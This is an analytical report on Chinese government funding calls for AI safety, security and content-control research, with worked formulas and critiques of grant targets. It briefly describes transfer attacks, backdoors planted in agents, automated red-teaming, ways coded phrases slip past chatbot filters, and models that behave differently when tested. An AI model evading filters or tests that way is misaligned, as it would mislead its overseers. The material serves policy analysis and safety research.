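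NSFC also asked for transfer attacks that need few resources. In a transfer attack, the attacker can't see inside the target model, so he works on a similar model that he can inspect. He searches for the small change to an input that most increases the similar model's error, then sends the changed input to the target. This often works because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Both testers and criminals can use the method to find weaknesses in commercial systems with few resources.

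Chinese groups had already published work on this subject too. Concordia AI reports that researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors in agents for web shopping and tool use, with substantial success. A Tsinghua University group simulated attacks at several levels of a multi-agent system. Teams like these could build on that work, so NSFC may have been following the field here more than leading it.

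### Neurons, watermarks and anomalies

Under "intrinsic safety and controllability", NSFC combined three tasks that have little in common.

The first task is to find out why models are fragile by looking inside them. NSFC named the reverse-engineering of neurons, the small units that make up a network, and analysis in the frequency domain, both as ways to make a model's workings visible. A simple way to study neuron j is to search for the input that excites it most:

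x* = the input x that maximises a_j(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where a_j(x) is the neuron's activity and the last term keeps the input from growing without limit. If the result looks like a stop sign, the neuron probably helps to recognise stop signs. A related search can reveal backdoors. For each possible label, the researcher looks for the smallest change that makes the network give that label to nearly every picture. A label that needs a far smaller change than the others suggests that someone has planted a trigger.

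Frequency analysis separates the gradual changes in an image, such as the shading of a sky, from the rapid ones, such as fine grain. Some attacks add fine-grained patterns that people overlook but that show up when the researcher plots the rapid changes separately.

Both methods are harder to apply to language models. A trigger can be any phrase, so there are far more candidates to search, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Concordia AI found in May 2024 that Chinese researchers did less work on interpreting the most capable models than on other kinds of safety research. New money was most likely to make a difference in this part of the 2024 call.

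The second task is copyright protection. NSFC wanted watermarks and fingerprints that let an owner prove that someone has copied a model, even when the owner can only send the suspect model questions and read its replies. To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give odd answers to secret questions. If an unrelated model would give the expected answer one time in ten, eight matches out of eight would happen by chance once in 100 million. A fingerprint requires no extra training because it uses peculiar answers that the model already gives. A thief may be able to weaken either kind of evidence by training the copy further.

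Neither technique makes a model's answers less harmful, though they could help safety indirectly, for instance by tracing a copy whose safeguards someone has removed. NSFC asked for them under the heading of copyright protection, and Concordia AI, which separates AI safety from AI security, puts the protection of model weights under security.

The third task is anomaly detection and correction. One way to do it is to record a model's internal activity, h, during normal use and then measure how unusual each new case is:

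D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here μ is the average activity and Σ describes how its parts vary together. When D exceeds a threshold, the system can withhold the answer or push the activity back towards normal. The method's weakness is that it detects unusual activity rather than harmful activity, so it may flag a question in a rare dialect and miss a fluent lie.

NSFC asked teams to detect "abnormal behaviour" in the interaction between models and users, without specifying whose behaviour. A team could build a monitor that detects a misbehaving model, or one that reports users who ask suspicious questions.

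### Detecting generated content, red-teaming and fairness

The last direction pairs detecting generated content with value and ethics alignment. NSFC called detectors unreliable and wanted ones that work across different settings and kinds of media. A detector that has learned to spot one image generator's flaws often fails on images from the next generator, which have different flaws.

Watermarks in the content itself offer another way, if the generator's developer cooperates. For text, the developer can use a secret key to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" before each word and make the model choose green words slightly more often. A detector with the key counts the green words, g, among T words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, it computes

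z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

If 130 of 200 words are green, z is 4.2, which ordinary text would reach about once in 90,000 cases. Thorough rewriting can remove the signal. Concordia AI lists papers on watermarking language models by groups at Fudan University and ByteDance, both from before the 2024 call.

NSFC also named red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Many teams automate it by having one model write requests, the target model answer them, and a judge score the answers. Successful attacks become new training examples. Automated red-teaming is the practical counterpart to the attack-resistant alignment in the 2023 call, and it depends just as heavily on the judge.

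The final task is to test for unfairness and repair it. A tester can give a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare how often it recommends men and women. If it recommends 60% of the men and 45% of the women, developers can reduce the 15-point gap by training on balanced examples, adding a penalty for the gap to the training objective, or adjusting the model's outputs. NSFC didn't specify which groups to compare or which measure of fairness to use. The choice of measure matters because, when the predicted outcome really occurs more often in one group than another, a classifier that makes mistakes can't equalise every common measure at once.

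### Whom the research protects

The two calls combine work for users, model owners and officials who control content. The table groups the tasks by who would most likely benefit, though some could fit more than one group, depending on how a team carries them out.

| Task | Call | Mainly protects | Use for content control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Both | Users and the public | Yes, if officials set the values |
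| Automatic evaluation | 2023 | Users | Yes, if "harmless" includes political rules |
| Risk tests for agents | 2024 | Users and companies that run agents | Little |
| Neuron and frequency analysis | 2024 | Users, against hidden flaws and backdoors | Little |
| Model watermarks and fingerprints | 2024 | Owners of models | Little |
| Anomaly detection | 2024 | Users or operators | Yes, if it monitors users |
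| Detection of generated content | 2024 | The public, against fakes | Yes |
| Red-teaming | 2024 | Users | Yes, if testers look for forbidden topics |
| Fairness repair | 2024 | People whom the model treats worse | Little |

Value alignment is the most ambiguous term. In 2023 NSFC referred to "human" value preferences, and in 2024 to values and ethics. Neither guide contains the phrase "core socialist values", the official formula that Chinese regulators apply to AI content, but companies that deploy models have to deal with it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample safety questions written partly by a key body in drafting a national standard. Some of them check whether a model's answers treat advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, or academic research as possible extremism.

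RLHF works equally well for either set of values. The reward model learns to give low scores to whatever the people comparing answers mark down, whether that is instructions for making a bomb or criticism of the government, and the algorithm is the same in both cases. FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests standard kinds of harmlessness along with Chinese values such as harmony, according to Concordia AI. A funded project's comparison data and test questions would therefore be a better guide to its purpose than its title.

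In the same call, under "disruptive" generative technology, NSFC also funded research on models with more human-like personalities that can regulate the emotions of individuals and groups and improve users' moods and behaviour. It asked for tests in fields such as psychological counselling. Such models could help people who have no therapist, but they could also help a company or government influence people without their noticing. NSFC attached no safeguards to this research direction.

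### The calls compared

| | 2023 call | 2024 call |
|---|---|---|
| Planned total | 3m yuan | 35m yuan |
| Projects | 6 of 0.5m yuan | 10–15, averaging 2–3m yuan |
| Length | 1 year | 2 years |
| Directions | 6 | 12 |
| Directions on safety | 1, and 1 in part | 3 |
| Counts towards the two-project limit | No | Yes, once NSFC accepts the application |
| Tests on domestic hardware and software | Only in the direction on cheaper training | Every proposal should cover them |
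| Plan for open-source release | Not mentioned | Every proposal should include one |

Total funding grew almost twelvefold, but the share of directions on safety didn't clearly rise. It was one in six in 2023, or two in six if evaluation counts as safety, and three in twelve in 2024. If NSFC split the money evenly between directions, safety would get 0.5 to 1 million yuan under the 2023 call and about 8.75 million under the 2024 call. Even the larger sum is small for the department, which allowed up to 15 million yuan for a single project in its 2025 list of major projects, *信息科学部重大项目指南*.

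The larger grants came with more conditions. A 2024 grant counted toward the researcher's limit of two projects, and NSFC barred anyone who had already won an NSFC project of 2 million yuan or more that year. The agency encouraged universities, institutes and companies to apply together, and let teams choose which parts of a direction to cover.

In the introduction to its 2024 guide, NSFC "encourages" teams to validate their work on Chinese hardware and software, but under the application rules each proposal should show how the team will do this. This could mean extra work for teams in the safety directions, since many tools for analysing neural networks run on Nvidia chips and would need adapting. It could also be useful if teams discover that a safeguard behaves differently on another chip.

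The open-source condition has mixed effects too. Other researchers can check a published alignment method, and smaller companies can use it. But publishing a transfer attack also helps attackers, and releasing a detector makes it easier to find edits that get past it. NSFC included no exception for such cases.

### How outsiders read the 2023 call

Concordia AI called the grants under the 2023 call NSFC's first projects on value alignment. It counted two of the six directions as safety research and took the call as a sign that AI safety had begun to get more attention in national science funding. "First" applies to work NSFC requested, and researchers may have won earlier grants for similar work they proposed themselves in the yearly round.

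Concordia AI listed two other NSFC calls with some safety content. One was the 2024 round of small grants in the major research plan on explainable AI. The other was a joint call with the telecoms company China Unicom, in which one of 19 directions, on large speech-synthesis models, included value alignment and bias. It offered 2.6 million yuan per project, nearly as much as the 2023 call's six grants combined.

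Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), published the day before applications opened, was more cautious. The Shanghai-based news site cited Concordia AI's view that China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research, and said it was unclear whether the new grants signalled a change. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who works on interpretability, told the site he estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because funding was inadequate, especially from industry. He also said such work doesn't necessarily bring career rewards.

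The 2023 call offered Fu's colleagues little on either count, since a one-year grant of 500,000 yuan supports only a small team. The 2024 call is better evidence for Concordia AI's more hopeful reading, because NSFC returned to the subject within a year with larger grants and more safety topics.

### Winners and later calls

A limited search found no list of the projects funded under either call. Project titles don't reliably show which call funded them, because applicants chose their own titles and had to name the call only at the start of the proposal's text. The completion reports should eventually identify the funded projects. Reports for the 2023 call were due by the end of April 2025. Projects under the 2024 call run until 31 December 2026, and their reports are due by 1 March 2027.

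Some alignment research also won funding in the yearly round. TsinghuaC3I's *Two of our post-docs win NSFC Young Scientists Fund grants* (2024), an announcement from a Tsinghua University research centre, reports a grant for Ning Ding's project on the "alignment of general foundation models for professional scenarios". The programme's average success rate that year was 15.54%. Judging by its title, the project is at least partly about making models useful to professionals, which researchers also call alignment.

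"Alignment" can have a much broader meaning. East China Normal University announced in August 2024 that He Jiaxun, a professor of management, had won a four-year NSFC grant for "AI alignment computing" of brand values. His subject is how companies can use AI to build products and brand strategies. A search for "alignment" (对齐) in grant titles would return both his project and work on harmful answers.

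The same search found no NSFC call from 2025 or 2026 with a comparable group of safety directions, though NSFC continued to issue special calls about AI. One of them was for the use of AI in materials science. NSFC (2025) planned about 15 grants of one million yuan for pairs of young researchers, one from each field, and five or six grants of two million yuan. The total of 25 to 27 million yuan over three years was less than in the 2024 call but far more than in the 2023 one. The department still had an interest in safety, and in spring 2025 NSFC listed progress on the safety of large language models among the funded results on the department's website.

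## The national major project on next-generation AI

The national major project on AI pays teams of up to ten institutions to build AI technology that meets set targets. It is separate from NSFC's grants. It began under the heading Science and Technology Innovation 2030, to carry out the State Council's 2017 plan for AI. English sources translate the 新一代 in its name as "new-generation" or "next-generation".

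The science ministry's first guide for the programme, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, called for China to take a leading position in AI and use it to drive the economy and society, while dealing properly with any new problems. The goals have since grown. The programme's project office aims for a world-leading level overall and for wider use of AI in the economy, society and national defence in *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*.

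### Who runs it and who may apply

The science ministry wrote the guides until 2022. It sent a copy of the 2022 guide to its High Technology Research and Development Center, which the 2023 reform moved to NSFC. The centre still manages national programmes, and in August 2026 it invited bids for a study on how to supervise national major projects at every stage. It is unclear whether the centre still handles the AI project.

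Today the project office writes the guides and a lead body receives the results. The office doesn't name the lead body in its 2026 guide, although some teams must run their software on that body's system. The arrangement is clearer in the major project on brain science, where NSFC is the lead body and publishes the guide itself.

Universities, research institutes and companies may apply. A project leader needs a senior title or a doctorate, so the programme is open to some researchers whom NSFC's plan on explainable AI excludes. For the 2026 round, leaders must have been born in 1966 or later and work on the project for at least six months a year, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). Foreign scientists employed by mainland institutions may also lead projects. In 2022 the ministry generally barred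 experts who had helped to write the guide from applying, which limited their chance to write topics for themselves.

In 2021 applicants had to submit an outline of about 3,000 characters and then a full proposal that covered every assessment target of the topic (science ministry, 2021).

The table shows the rounds with published guides. Matching funds are money the team must find elsewhere, such as from a company or a local government.

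| Guide | Tasks | Planned central funding | Minimum matching funds per yuan of central money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870m yuan | None for theory, 1 yuan for key technologies, 2 for sensors and chips |
| 2020 | 22 | 560m yuan | None for theory, 1 yuan for sensors and chips, 2 for the rest |
| 2021 | 21 | 534m yuan | None for theory, 2 yuan for most other tasks, 4 for two farming tasks |
| 2022 | 16 | 472m yuan | None for theory, most AI for science and one legal study, 2 yuan for the rest |
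| 2026, first batch | 6 | Not stated | 4 yuan for every task |

The 2021 figures come from the science ministry's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021).

Projects are large by NSFC's standards. If the ministry had funded the maximum of 39 projects in 2018, they would have averaged about 22 million yuan each. The maximum in 2022 was 53, including eight projects for young scientists of up to 5 million yuan each. At that maximum, the other 45 would have averaged about 9.6 million, more than three times the average NSFC planned in its 2024 call.

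Requiring matching funds changes which safety research is possible. A chip company may pay for a tool that tests its products, but few sponsors have a reason to pay for a study of how models deceive people. In 2018 a team could study the security of neural networks without a sponsor because the topic counted as theory.

### Safety in the guides of 2018 and 2020

Before issuing the 2018 guide, the ministry published a consultation draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*. The draft's topic on new neural networks covered explainability. In the final version, the ministry added the security of neural networks and attacks on them (神经网络对抗和安全性), so a safety subject can enter a guide after the consultation draft is published.

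Under another topic, on keeping people involved in AI decisions, the ministry wanted to avoid "loss of control of the system" (系统失控) caused by the technology's limits. The topic is about people and machines solving complex problems together, so the ministry probably meant an operator who can't correct a faulty system. AI safety researchers use similar words for one of their central worries, a model that resists correction.

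It set no numbers for either topic and told applicants to propose their own targets. Two years later, in *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, it gave AI safety a task of its own, with targets. The team had to build a theory of AI safety and a platform for verifying it, using two main approaches:

- Testing looks for failures. In differential testing, for example, engineers give the same input to several models and examine the cases where the models disagree.
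- Formal verification, for an image classifier f and a photograph x, means proving that f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d of size up to ε.

The team had to develop at least three automated techniques for attack and defence. Its verification method had to work on at least three common types of deep learning model with a million parameters or more, and its combined software and hardware checks had to work on at least three kinds of hardware. It also had to build a platform where attackers and defenders could compete.

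These targets make the task checkable, but the ministry left out the two numbers that matter most for robustness, which are the size of the change the network must withstand (ε) and the share of photographs for which the proof must succeed. A team could meet the target by proving robustness to changes of one brightness level per pixel, out of 256, although researchers often test image classifiers against changes of eight. Proofs for larger changes are harder, especially in big networks.

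The ministry used a more subjective measure for a car whose driver and computer share control. The system had to score at least 8 out of 10 in drivers' ratings of its predictability and their satisfaction with it. These ratings record how the drive felt, and drivers may feel comfortable even when they are in danger.

### The 2022 draft, topic by topic

The ministry's 2022 consultation draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议（征求意见稿）*, contains 16 topics, four of which mention safe, trustworthy, robust or controllable AI. The table compares these four with the final guide of August 2022, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*.

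| Topic in the draft | Safety wording | Targets in the draft | Targets in the final guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Frontier research across disciplines | "Safe and trustworthy" (安全可信) AI as one of several bottlenecks | Applicants propose their own | Applicants propose their own |
| 3.1 People and machines working together | "Trustworthy" strategies for cooperation | A set of measures that includes trustworthiness, with no threshold | The same, plus a 20% rise in users' trust |
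| 3.3 Key technologies for foundation models | Trustworthiness through explainability, and robustness | "Significantly" better robustness | Trustworthiness up 20%, robustness still "significantly" better |
| 5.5 Legislation for trustworthy AI | Controllability and four other qualities of algorithms | Numbers of analyses, experiments and documents | Similar numbers, with more detail |

Two more topics use the word *anquan* in other senses. One is about farming disasters and food security (粮食安全). The other is about game-playing AI for "livelihood, security and other" uses, a phrase the ministry removed from the final text.

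Topic 1.1 has the broadest wording on safety but the weakest obligation to study it. Up to eight teams of young scientists could win grants under the topic, and each could choose which parts of the research content to study, so all eight could leave safety out.

None of the four topics covers content security or training a model to follow stated values. Like NSFC's guide of that year, the final guide predates ChatGPT.

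### Legislation for trustworthy AI, from content to targets

The topic on legislation is the only one of the four devoted wholly to trustworthy AI. The ministry wanted a team to work on five subjects:

1. Whether existing laws still work when AI is involved, with social experiments and a road map for new legislation.
2. The law on data, with a plan for a legal system suited to AI.
3. The law on algorithms. The team had to study transparency, fairness, inclusiveness, controllability and accountability, then propose legislation and a system of audits.
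4. Risk assessment for AI products, including technical standards that sort risks by type and level.
5. The legal conditions for particular industries, such as self-driving cars, medicine and the courts.

The ministry turned this into a list of countable tasks. In the draft, the team had to analyse at least ten existing legal regimes, build one system for identifying and assessing product risks, and examine the legal conditions of at least two industries. It also had to run five social experiments, plan the future of law as an academic subject and build a software platform. Finally, it had to produce 21 documents, including ten survey reports and two draft proposals for legislation.

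In the final guide, the ministry replaced the separate quotas with a combined minimum of 20 documents of several kinds. It also raised some targets, requiring the risk system to cover at least three types of risk and at least three universities to use the academic plan.

Reviewers can check every item on this list, but the list omits controllability. The team has to study the controllability of algorithms, yet it could meet all the targets without deciding what a controllable algorithm is, and its three types of risk could be privacy breaches, discrimination and accidents. Counting draft laws also doesn't show whether they are any good. The ministry did exempt the topic from the matching-funds requirement, which suits work that no company is likely to sponsor.

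### How a vague aim becomes a number

The draft required a platform for scientific computing to have "clearly improved" efficiency over traditional methods. The final guide required an improvement of at least 100% at the same computing power and precision. Two reviewers would probably reach the same verdict on the new target because it includes a quantity, a baseline and a threshold.

Trustworthiness is harder. In the final version of topic 3.3, a foundation model, meaning a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, must become 20% more trustworthy once the team adds knowledge to it, and the gain must pass a significance test. Suppose a team measures trustworthiness as the share of factual questions that the model answers correctly, and this share rises from 60% to 72%. If the team asks each version n different questions, it can compute

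z = (0.72 − 0.60) / √[2 × 0.66 × (1 − 0.66) / n],

where 0.66 is the average of the two shares. With 100 questions z is 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the gain could be luck. With 200 questions z is 2.5, and the result passes. The test rules out chance but can't show that factual accuracy was the right thing to measure, and the ministry didn't define trustworthiness. A team could choose whichever measure improves most easily. Oddly, the ministry gave no number for robustness, the quality that researchers already know how to measure.

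The ministry reduced this freedom by requiring teams under topic 3.3 to take the same tests on a platform it chose. It also made these projects one year long, with further funding for the best, so it could update the tests as models changed.

The new target for topic 3.1 may do harm. The ministry wants users to trust the system 20% more, and it names self-driving cars as a use. Suppose a driving assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, and the driver can't tell which. If she follows 70% of them, she acts on 70 wrong ones. If her trust rises by 20% and she follows 84%, she acts on 84 wrong ones, and the system meets the target. A safer target would measure how much more often users follow right suggestions than wrong ones. In this example, that difference is zero at both levels of trust.

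The ministry added thresholds to some topics but removed one from a topic on AI in education. That topic originally required 85% accuracy in predicting how well pupils learn. In the final guide, the ministry instead asked for a way to assess whether the model's explanations are reasonable. Developing such a method can be useful safety research, provided that the team doesn't tailor it to its own model.

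### Questions that no target captures

Some failures are too rare for a test to rule out. If a system fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 1,000 clean trials the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. To show that a serious failure occurs less than once in a million uses, a team would need about three million clean trials under realistic conditions. A guide could require that many trials for software, but hardly for robots or cars.

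A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. More trials don't help then, because they all measure its behaviour during tests. Researchers would have to find out what the model represents internally, and they don't yet know which measurement would be conclusive.

More generally, funders can set a threshold only when they know roughly what success looks like. It is an open question whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are its real reasons, and the most useful finding might be that they often aren't. A funder could ask for ten experiments on this, but a target of 90% would be meaningless. A percentage also can't answer questions of value, such as whose preferences a model should follow.

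The ministry could still fund such work by letting applicants set their own targets, as it did in 2018 and for young scientists in 2022. But applicants tend to promise what they already know they can deliver.

### What the public can read of the 2025 and 2026 rounds

The science ministry's service website has the 2018 and 2020 guides. It marked the 2022 guide as visible only to registered users of the national science and technology management system, but Peking University's medical campus has a copy on its website.

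*Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025), a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology, lists the application period (7 to 30 November) and who may lead a project, but not the research topics. Limited searches found no public copy of the guide itself.

The guide for the major project's first batch of 2026 covers four directions and six tasks over two years. The project office plans at most 43 projects, nearly all on AI for science, including the agents, databases and computing systems it needs. In June 2026, NYU Shanghai told its researchers to log in to an online system or write to its grants office to see the full guide, but South China Agricultural University has a publicly accessible, watermarked copy on its server that includes the assessment targets.

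Three of the 43 are about safety. Under the heading of a safe and trustworthy service platform for scientific discovery, the project office wants tools that detect and repair scientific hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. The tools must also catch invented references, infeasible experiments, and tampering with the external software an agent uses. The project office calls part of this "mechanism alignment" (机理对齐), meaning that a model's reasoning should agree with scientific laws. The term is unrelated to value alignment. Three teams will work on the task in parallel, an arrangement the office calls a horse race.

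The targets are unusually precise. Each team must find at least 90% of false references, trace data to its source with at least 85% accuracy, and build tests for ten or more specialist fields. It must also cut the average hallucination rate by at least 15% without making the model worse at other tasks. But the targets still depend heavily on definitions. For example, if the hallucination rate starts at 20%, a 15% cut could bring it down to 17% or, if measured in percentage points, to 5%.

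The target for detecting false references has a similar gap. The project office requires 90% for both the detection rate and the accuracy (准确率). Suppose that 50 of 1,000 references are false and a tool catches 45 of them. If accuracy means the share of all 1,000 references that the tool judges correctly, it can also wrongly flag 95 genuine ones and still reach 90%. Only about a third of its warnings would be right. If accuracy means the share of warnings that are right, it can wrongly flag at most five.

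The office requires the scientific agents in the same guide to reach a task success rate of at least 95% and at least 30,000 users. It also wants them to run with *anquan*, but none of the targets measures this, so a team whose agents never order a dangerous experiment would get no credit for it.

Outside researchers can therefore study only some of the programme's priorities, using copies of the guides that universities happen to post and could remove at any time. Because the 2025 text is missing, nobody can conclude from the public guides that the programme ignored value alignment or dangerous capabilities that year. The 2026 guide omits the budget, which earlier guides gave, so outsiders can count its safety projects but can't work out their share of the money. The 2026 guide's title refers to "openly announced projects" (公开项目), which suggests that the office may award others without an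 open call. At least one other national major project is more open, since NSFC attached the 2026 guide on brain science to a public notice.

### How it differs from an NSFC grant

NSFC's purpose is mainly scientific. In its 2026 guide for explainable AI, NSFC focuses on the basic scientific problems of AI and also hopes to train researchers. The major project's office wants its teams to deliver working parts of a larger system. The hallucination tools must run as separate services or plug-ins, be shown to work in three research fields and become part of a shared platform.

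The two funders therefore expect different evidence of success on similar subjects. In its 2024 call, NSFC asked for red-teaming and value alignment methods but set no thresholds. A team could succeed by explaining why a kind of attack works. On the major project, an explanation is useful only if it helps the team reach the required figures. NSFC also lets grant holders report honest failures. In the major project's 2020 and 2022 rounds, the ministry could fund two rival teams on one task and decide after the first stage how to support each.

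The funders' roles overlap. NSFC sets numerical targets for its largest grants under the plan on explainable AI, while the major project's theory topics of 2018 resembled NSFC's. The 2020 task shows how close the overlap can be, since its team needed new mathematics to verify a million-parameter network and also had to deliver a platform that others could use. Research on network attacks that have little to do with AI models falls mostly under a separate cybersecurity major project.

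## Cybersecurity programmes and research on content security

Some funding for AI safety comes through programmes first set up to defend against hackers. Two of these are central: the cyberspace sections of the key R&D programme, and a national major project on cyberspace security, which is separate from the major project on AI. Both fund some work on the security of AI models, and the key R&D programme has also funded research on content security.

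### The key R&D programme's cyberspace sections

The first programme, "Cyberspace Security" (网络空间安全), ran from 2016 to 2020. The science ministry planned 399 million yuan for 14 tasks in its application guidelines for 2017 (*“网络空间安全”重点专项2017年度项目申报指南*) and 153 million for six tasks in those for 2018 (*“网络空间安全”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南*, 2017). The programme had five research directions, on protecting networks, data, online identity and digital assets, and on testing. None of their titles mentioned content.

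Its successor, "Cyberspace Security Governance" (网络空间安全治理), began in 2021 with a research direction called "network nuisance and content governance" (网络公害与内容治理). The ministry uses "nuisance" for fraud, extortion, malicious software and the online black market. The table lists the topics that deal with AI models or what people post and read.

| Round | Planned central funding | Tasks | On the security of AI models | On online content or opinion |
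|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 255m yuan | 15 | Defences and tests for AI models | Recognising web pages, images and videos in encrypted traffic |
| 2022 | 366m yuan | 26 | Evaluating AI algorithms, protecting models that several parties train together | False information, recommendation algorithms |
| 2023 | 228m yuan | 19 | Attacks on self-driving systems, in part | Users' views and intentions, spread of public opinion |
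| 2024 | 40m yuan | 8 | Secure training data for a large model in the water industry | None |

The figures for the first three rounds come from the science ministry's guides for 2021 (*“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2021年度项目申报指南*), 2022 and 2023. The ministry showed the 2023 guide only to registered users, but a Hong Kong university's Shenzhen institute has posted it. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Office, China's internet regulator, published the 2024 round. A Hong Kong Baptist University notice lists that round's eight directions, which are mostly about encryption and the protection of railways, container terminals and shipping hubs.

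Content research left the public list in the year the regulator took over the funding call. The regulator had not necessarily lost interest. The section may have been winding down, since its goals were set for 2025, and the budget had room for few topics. A neighbouring section on public security, courts and social governance had 235 million yuan for 16 tasks in *“社会治理与智慧社会科技支撑（平安中国）”重点专项2025年度项目申报指南*. Teams that use AI in that section must follow the state's ethical norms for AI, which the cyberspace guides of 2021 to 2023 did not require.

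### The major project's third batch

The major project on cyberspace security offers even less on content. Its third call, *国家网络空间安全国家科技重大专项第三批项目申报指南（公开类）*, lists ten topics for 12 three-year projects. None of the topics is about generated content, deepfakes or false information. The call covers only the project's "public class", so there may be other, unpublished topics.

Three topics deal partly with protecting AI models:

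- **Cloud computing.** Teams must protect data while a model trains or answers questions, and must identify and block "abnormal behaviour" by large models with an accuracy above 90%.
- **Confidential computing**, which processes data inside a protected part of a chip. The team must run a language model of at least seven billion parameters this way on at least two kinds of Chinese processor.
- **Deep-space networks.** Teams must defend AI on board satellites, for instance against attacks that drain its energy.

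The cloud topic is the closest to AI safety. Two teams will study how to train and run models on encrypted data, even when one party violates the protocol. The protection may reduce the model's accuracy by at most 1%, and answers must take less than five times as long as under weaker protection that assumes everyone follows the protocol. These targets are about keeping data secret. Only the target on abnormal behaviour concerns what the model does, and the organisers don't define "abnormal". It could mean leaking a password, obeying an attacker's hidden instruction or writing forbidden text.

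The deep-space topic is also the only one that includes information filtering. Teams must identify and control "specific key information" and filter large data streams with an accuracy above 80%. The quoted phrase may refer to malicious commands or to content that satellites deliver to users on the ground.

Other projects in the batch use AI for ordinary security work. One team will use language models to write rules for finding software flaws. Another will use them to help prove that programs are correct, and its software must prove at least 30% of the theorems without human help.

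### Two content topics from 2022

The major project has little on content, so the 2022 key R&D guide better shows what officials wanted. One of its topics is detecting false information on social networks and tracing its source. The ministry reserved this topic for young scientists and planned 2 million yuan for it, about 0.5% of that year's funding.

The team had to model how false information spreads on at least three typical social networks. It also had to develop detection methods that work without a post's content and tracing methods that work with data on only part of the network. Without the content, detection must rely on how a post spreads, such as how fast and through which accounts.

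The ministry wanted algorithms for "dismantling" a network, which means finding the few accounts whose removal would break it into small pieces. One established method, Collective Influence (CI), gives account i the score

CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × Σ (kⱼ − 1),

where kᵢ is the account's number of connections and the sum runs over all accounts j a fixed number of steps away. The program removes the account with the highest score, recalculates and repeats. The team had to beat CI and a rival method that uses machine learning, and to process ten million accounts within ten minutes. On a real platform, "removing" an account would mean suspending it or limiting its reach, whether or not its owner had posted anything false.

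For tracing, a standard approach counts the orders in which a post could have travelled. If the connections among the n accounts that shared it form a tree, the number of possible orders starting from account v is

n! / ∏ T_u(v),

where T_u(v) is the number of accounts that could have received the post only through u, counting u itself. With three accounts in a line, A–B–C, the post could have started at B in two orders (B, A, C or B, C, A), but at A or C in only one each. If all orders are equally likely, B is the best guess.

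The ministry's numerical targets are looser than they look. The system may monitor at most 10% of accounts, and it must detect dangerous false information, on average, before the information reaches 1% of the network. It must also narrow the possible sources to at most 1% of accounts. In a network of ten million accounts, a system could meet these targets even if false posts reached almost 100,000 accounts on average before detection and investigators were left with 100,000 possible sources.

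The second topic covers the security of recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees next. The team had to define at least 40 indicators for monitoring them and sort at least three million users of two major Chinese platforms into detailed groups. The groups had to include minors and people in "special occupations", which the ministry didn't define. For at least ten groups, the system had to track in real time the spread of harmful information and of "positive energy" (正能量), the official term for uplifting content in line with the Party's message.

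The ministry also wanted the team to steer the algorithm. Information that users would not normally prefer had to get at least 30% exposure, and the system had to recognise such steered items with at least 80% accuracy. The ministry's stated aim was to identify outside interference and make use of it (识别与利用), so the state could use the research to manipulate recommendations itself, as well as to stop outsiders from doing so.

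### Detecting, classifying and filtering

Other parts of content security deal directly with media and text. To detect a face-swapped video, a program typically finds the face in each frame and has a neural network estimate how much likelier the frame would be in a fake than in a genuine video. It then adds up the evidence:

S = Σ log [P(frame | fake) / P(frame | real)].

If S is high enough, the program labels the video a fake. Many frames with weak evidence can add up to a confident result, but the sum overstates the certainty because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and tend to cause the same errors. Platforms also compress videos, which can erase the traces that the network relies on. Some detectors therefore check whether the lips match the sound, for example whether the mouth closes on a "b" or "p".

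For forbidden text, engineers collect examples that people have labelled and train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a new text is forbidden. Someone must then decide how high p has to be before the system removes the text. If a missed text costs the company C_miss and a wrongful removal costs it C_false, removal is cheaper whenever

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a banned text and wrongly removing a legal one harm a company equally, it does best to delete any text with more than a 50% probability of being banned. If the authorities punish misses so heavily that a miss is nine times as harmful to the company as a wrongful removal, this threshold falls to 10%, and the company will delete many texts that are probably harmless. The amount of legal speech removed therefore depends on penalties as well as on the classifier's quality. Users also adapt, for instance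 by replacing a banned word with characters that sound the same.

Chatbot filters apply such classifiers to both the user's request and the model's answer. If each classifier misses 10% of harmful exchanges and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. In practice, a coded phrase that gets past the first may well get past the second, especially if the same team trained both. Answers are also hard to filter because chatbots display text as they write it. The system can hold back a whole paragraph, which annoys users, or check a few words at a time and risk missing a meaning that becomes clear only at the end.

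The 2021 task on encrypted traffic is harder because the system has no text or pictures to classify, only the size and timing of data packets. Video services send films in pieces of varying size, and the sequence of sizes can identify a known film. The ministry wanted a system that could recognise at least 400,000 videos this way, each from no more than 30 seconds of viewing. Such a system can find copies of catalogued material and the people who watch them, but it can't assess the content of a new video.

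### What an accuracy target measures

Under the 2023 guide, the bodies that manage the projects judge results through expert review, tests by a recognised third party or trials by the departments that will use the system. A fair test of a classifier needs labelled examples that the developers have never seen. These examples should include material from a later period and from people trying to evade the system, because rumours and evasion tricks change quickly.

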